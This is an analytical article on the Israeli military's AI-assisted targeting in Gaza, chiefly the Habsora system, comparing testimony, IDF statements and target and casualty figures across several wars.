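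Some errors instead make the estimate too high, since a person with two phones could be counted twice. A more accurate district total would not help much in estimating how many people are in a single building, because families in wartime often gather in one house and leave another empty. The estimate can also go out of date. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In November 2023, an air strike aimed at a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad killed two women. Officers had last located him seven hours earlier, and he was no longer there.

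The soldier thought the military might otherwise have phoned residents to ask whether they were at home, which would have been slower but more accurate. From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the sector model. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians, but internal assessments recorded little or no action for at least several weeks.

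The IDF replied that it used neighbourhood evacuation rates only occasionally and added precautions such as visual surveillance where it could. It conceded that officers had lacked time or resources for some checks during certain phases of the war. It made a serious legal argument that this was not unlawful, because commanders are judged on the information reasonably available before a strike, but that does not make the estimate more accurate.

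The IDF also said its methods had "high accuracy rates". To know that, it would have to compare its estimates with the number of civilians its strikes killed. But 11 officers involved in choosing targets told Kingsley that post-strike reviews rarely attempted such a count. According to Ben Kimon, the IDF says it does assess unintended civilian harm, and that these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Reviews of selected incidents may uncover serious mistakes without showing how accurate the estimates are overall.

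### The claim that software reduces harm

The IDF's statement to the Washington Post that its tools had minimised collateral damage is plausible for some kinds of software. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, gives the example of attacking a building from different directions. Bombing one side may damage the house next door, while the other side faces open ground. A model of the surroundings can help planners choose the safer direction.

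Rott, however, is describing software for planning a strike, while Habsora mainly suggests where to strike. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told the Post that faster targeting, doubts about accuracy and a higher tolerance for civilian deaths could together raise the death toll. The death toll could rise even if each strike did less harm, if the military carried out many more of them. The IDF offered no comparison with strikes planned without the tools. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser who supports military use of AI, thought it had transformed the pace of the work but not its quality.

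### New testimony in "NAZA"

The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, added more witnesses in September 2026. Abraham and his co-director, Rachel Szor, write in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They had already published some of the testimony in +972, Local Call and the Guardian, so the film partly presents existing evidence more fully and is not an independent check on it.

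According to The National's *Naza review* (2026), one officer described hundreds of cases in which he knew families were at home, heard a television or a crying baby, and then approved bombing them. Another witness said that twenty expected civilian deaths had become a benchmark. That number fits the Level Three limit that Kingsley reported.

The film adds much less about Habsora. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that officers described an AI-assisted system that found targets with data from thousands of hacked phones. They said the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's phone, could be enough to trigger a strike. The report does not name the system, and the example is about locating a person, which is closer to the reported purpose of Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" than to a search for buildings.

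Abraham also told Balmer that the expected toll could sometimes reach 500. The IDF says it never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza expected to kill close to that many civilians. Kingsley reported that an order of 8 October 2023 allowed all strikes together to endanger up to 500 civilians in one day. The military removed that limit two days later.

The IDF's broader objection is that the interviewees mostly saw the early intelligence work. An analyst might record a high estimate and never learn that planners later reduced it by choosing a smaller weapon, waiting for a better time or using newer evacuation data. According to i24NEWS, the Guardian replied that some interviewees had taken part in the final approval of strikes, and that it had checked their accounts against leaked classified documents and investigations of individual attacks. If so, the IDF's objection is not enough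 to dismiss all the testimony, but it is still a good reason to ask which stage each witness saw.

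## How many targets were produced and what the numbers show

The many figures Israeli officials have given for targets in Gaza count four different things, though news reports often treat them as one running total. A figure may count targets generated, meaning proposed by software or an analyst; targets an officer has approved for the target bank; targets struck; or bombs dropped. The military may not strike every approved target, and it may drop one bomb or many on those it does strike. The IDF said it struck 2,687 targets and dropped 6,000 bombs in the first five days of the 2023 war, according to +972 Magazine. That is an average of 2.2 bombs per target, though one of the magazine's sources said bringing down a high-rise took six planes.

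The gap between generated and approved targets is the hardest to measure. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) cites a review of the May 2021 fighting by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America. The review found that the military had not kept data on the possible targets its analysts discarded. The institute worried that this could bias Habsora's training, which had plenty of examples of targets but none of things analysts had decided were not targets. Without those records, nobody can calculate how often analysts rejected the early suggestions.

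### Kochavi's two comparisons

In his November 2022 speech, Kochavi, the former chief of staff, said that the military now needed only "a month or two, depending on the arena", to identify as many targets as it used to identify in a year, JNS reported. That is six to twelve times as fast. In his 2023 interview with Ynet, he said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in May 2021 the directorate's "machine" generated 100 a day, half of which the military attacked. That daily rate is 730 times the earlier one.

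Kochavi may have been describing different things with the two figures. The 2022 figure covers several fronts, while the 2023 one compares a whole year with the busiest days of a war, when Hamas was revealing new positions by firing from them. But 50 a year cannot have included every target the military used to find. It struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken 105 years to find at that rate. He must have meant a narrower kind of target, or left out those found during fighting. The 2022 comparison is therefore more reliable.

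Tal Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser, gave Brumfiel a third estimate. He said that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Habsora and its associated systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which he described as at least 50 times as fast. However, he was comparing 20 officers with software that serves a unit of hundreds, and the targets it suggests still need approval.

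The war of May 2021 is the only one with public figures for the software's share of targets. A Unit 8200 commander said in a talk that the IDF had used data science to hit 450 targets, according to the NZ Herald. This fits Kochavi's account fairly well, because attacking 50 targets a day would add up to 450 in nine days of the eleven-day war. Brumfiel attributes about 200 targets to Habsora, and these may be among the 450. The military struck 1,500 targets in that war, so the software's share was about 13% using Brumfiel's figure and 30% using the commander's.

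### 150 a day and 12,000 targets

In early November 2023, Ynet reported that the directorate had entered the war with "several thousand" targets in Gaza, had since tripled its list and was producing about 150 a day. At that rate, it would have added about 4,050 targets by 2 November, the war's 27th day. If those additions tripled the list, the list would have started at about 2,000 targets, which is just about compatible with "several thousand", and grown to about 6,000.

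That figure is not compatible with the report's other figure, 12,000, which the headline describes as targets identified and the text as targets struck. If the list had tripled to 12,000, it would have started at 4,000 and gained 8,000, or nearly 300 a day. The text is right that the 12,000 were targets struck. GNA's *Israel says it has hit more than 12,000 targets in Gaza* reports that the army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, announced the figure on 2 November as the number attacked, up from about 11,000 the day before. The IDF's *Daily Recap* (2023) for 8 November put the same count at more than 14,000.

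The military was therefore striking about 440 targets a day while the directorate reportedly produced 150. The rest presumably came from the pre-war bank, from troops and other units, or from repeated strikes on the same places. In a headline, The Jerusalem Post credited AI with all of the first 11,000 strikes, but at 150 a day the whole directorate, including its human analysts, would have produced only about 3,900 new targets by then. A senior officer had said earlier in 2023 that the military could generate targets faster than it attacked them, but on these figures that was no longer true once the war began.

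The historian Adam Raz calculated that the military was hitting roughly two targets a minute at the height of the bombing, the NZ Herald reported. Over a full day that would be 2,880 targets, more than five times the daily average for the first five days based on the IDF's totals, so the rate can only apply to short bursts.

### Five wars compared

+972 Magazine collected totals for the earlier wars in Gaza. The IDF's *Operational Update* (2023) confirms the figure of 15,000 for the latest one.

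| War | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The Israeli military struck about three times as many targets a day in 2023 as in 2021. But in 2021, when it already had Habsora, it struck fewer targets a day than in 2008–09 or 2012, so a faster supply of targets did not by itself produce faster bombing.

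The pace of strikes in the 2023 war was highest in the first five days, at 537 targets a day, when the military could still draw on the bank of targets it had built in peacetime. It then averaged about 400 a day until 1 November and about 440 over the next nine days. Habsora is therefore a poor explanation for the initial surge, but it could help explain why the pace held up. According to +972's intelligence sources, the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021, though it was striking only 100 to 200 a day.

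The pace eventually dropped. The IDF's *סיכום יום 28 11* (2023), a daily summary for 28 November, gives a total of more than 17,300 "strategic targets". That implies fewer than 200 a day after 10 November, even excluding the truce late that month, although the summary may not count quite the same things as the earlier figure. By mid-December the military said it was striking as many as 250 targets a day.

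### What the military was hitting

The sources in the +972 Magazine investigation divided the targets that Israeli aircraft struck into four rough categories. Tactical targets are ordinary military ones, such as rocket launchers, armed squads, weapons stores and headquarters. Underground targets are mostly tunnels, and bombing them can bring down the houses above. Power targets include high-rises, universities, banks and government offices. The last category is family homes, which the military bombs to kill a single resident it suspects of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

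On 11 October 2023, the IDF said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it had struck, or 49%, were power targets. Sources told +972 that such attacks are meant to put pressure on civilians. Three of these sources had helped plan or carry out earlier attacks of this kind. One source said that officers looked for high-rises with "half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas" and used it as an excuse to destroy the building.

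The IDF's spokesperson, however, said that the strikes had damaged operational headquarters and other assets that armed groups kept inside residential buildings. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said that every attack had a legitimate military target, but added that the air force was attacking whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner".

In the entire 2021 war, the military struck nine power targets, all of them high-rises. By the fifth day of the 2023 war, it had counted 312 in the Al-Furqan neighbourhood alone. One neighbourhood is unlikely to contain that many high-rises, so the military had probably begun to use the label more broadly, and the increase from nine to 1,329 overstates the change in what it bombed.

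Even so, these strikes are important evidence about the software's role, because +972's sources directly linked Habsora only to private homes. An officer can find a tower block without an algorithm. Software might help connect one of its floors to Hamas, but a former intelligence official said that anyone who wanted to make that connection always could, because Hamas was everywhere in Gaza.

Giving less warning could speed up attacks on high-rises without any new intelligence. The military used to empty a high-rise before bombing it, which took two to three hours. It used phone calls and warning missiles to get people out, and drone footage to check that they were leaving. +972 and Local Call found at least two cases in the 2023 war in which strikes without warning brought down residential towers. Tishler confirmed that the air force no longer fired small warning shots at roofs "where there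 is an enemy". The IDF said that it still warned people individually when circumstances allowed.

### Software or permission

The claim that Habsora kept the bombing going after the target bank ran low rests mainly on the two people who spoke to the Washington Post. Israeli officials also valued the wider project. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Prize 2024 Awarded for Groundbreaking Defense Technologies* (2024) lists a "Target Factory" project among five winners, for technologies the ministry considered critical in the war.

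Ben Daniel goes further in his +972 article of 30 November 2026. He calls the war a genocide and argues that Israel's leaders intended it and that AI gave them the means. His article opens with a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and ordered him to bring down buildings.

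The story comes from the Israeli journalist Nahum Barnea. The Libertarian Institute's *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (2025) also repeats it, but in its version Halevi says the military was striking 1,500 targets a day. Two days at that rate would exceed the IDF's total for the first five days, so Ben Daniel's version is more credible.

Ben Daniel argues that the government wanted more destruction than the army's procedures could sustain. He argues that AI made that destruction possible by producing targets quickly and by making mass bombardment look like thousands of separate decisions, each legally defensible. He also argues that greater precision becomes a reason to use force more often, so it does not mean restraint.

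The cabinet exchange is good evidence that approved targets were scarce, but weaker evidence that software ended the scarcity. An army can get more approvals by finding more sites or by approving sites it would once have refused, and Netanyahu was asking for something closer to the second. The military did not come near the pace he wanted. At its average rate over the following weeks, it would have passed 5,000 targets on about the eleventh day.

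*İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), a summary of the article by Anadolu Ajansı, Turkey's state news agency, includes no Israeli response. The IDF does not appear to have answered the article publicly by early December. Anadolu writes that the AI systems came into use after Netanyahu's demand. This is wrong for Habsora, which the military had used in 2021. The IDF had earlier told the Washington Post that claims that its use of AI endangers lives were "off the mark".

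The 2023 investigation named AI as only one of three likely causes of the destruction, along with wider authorisation to bomb targets that were not distinctly military and looser limits on civilian deaths. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) likewise points to a permissive policy on casualties as well as the AI system that marked people. On 9 October 2023, Hagari said publicly that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy".

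A target bank can grow without new intelligence if commanders approve more kinds of targets. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members, according to +972 Magazine. Once commanders accept even junior members' homes as targets, every member's address that intelligence already holds becomes a possible target. Habsora would matter most for finding the addresses that are missing.

The software and the looser rules multiply each other's effects, so no one can divide the strikes cleanly between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts find 100 sites a week and the rules allow strikes on a quarter of them, giving 25 strikes. Software that tripled the number of sites would add 50 strikes, and rules that allowed strikes on half the sites would add 25. Both changes together would give 150 strikes, an increase of 125, and 50 of the added strikes would require both changes. The two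 causes may not be independent, since some people familiar with the IDF's practices told the Post that automation had made the higher tolerance for civilian deaths possible by making it easy to generate targets among low-level militants.

Permission to strike probably explains more of the bombing in the first days, when the pace peaked and half the targets were power targets. Habsora is a more plausible explanation for the bombing in the weeks after the target bank ran low.

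### Strikes and deaths with no published origin

The IDF publishes how many targets it strikes without saying how it found them. Brumfiel could not find out how many of Habsora's suggestions the military had acted on, and the IDF did not respond directly to his questions about the system.

Even with a full list of Habsora's suggestions, it would be hard to tell which strikes resulted from the system, because the same rocket launcher might also appear in a drone operator's report and in the old target bank. A strike on the launcher is due to Habsora only if nobody would otherwise have found it in time.

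Deaths are even harder to attribute to Habsora. Ben Daniel cites more than 72,000 recorded deaths by February 2026 and about 193,000 damaged or destroyed buildings by July 2025, but these totals cover the whole war, regardless of what led to each attack. The UN counted 11,078 Palestinians killed by 11 November 2023, or about 0.7 for each target the IDF said it had struck, but this average doesn't help because the number of deaths varied widely between strikes. A strike on an empty launch pit may kill nobody, while residents said that about 120 people lay buried under the Al-Taj tower after a strike on 25 October. Habsora's share of the deaths could be much larger than its share of the strikes if it mostly suggested family homes, or much smaller if it mostly found launchers buried in fields.
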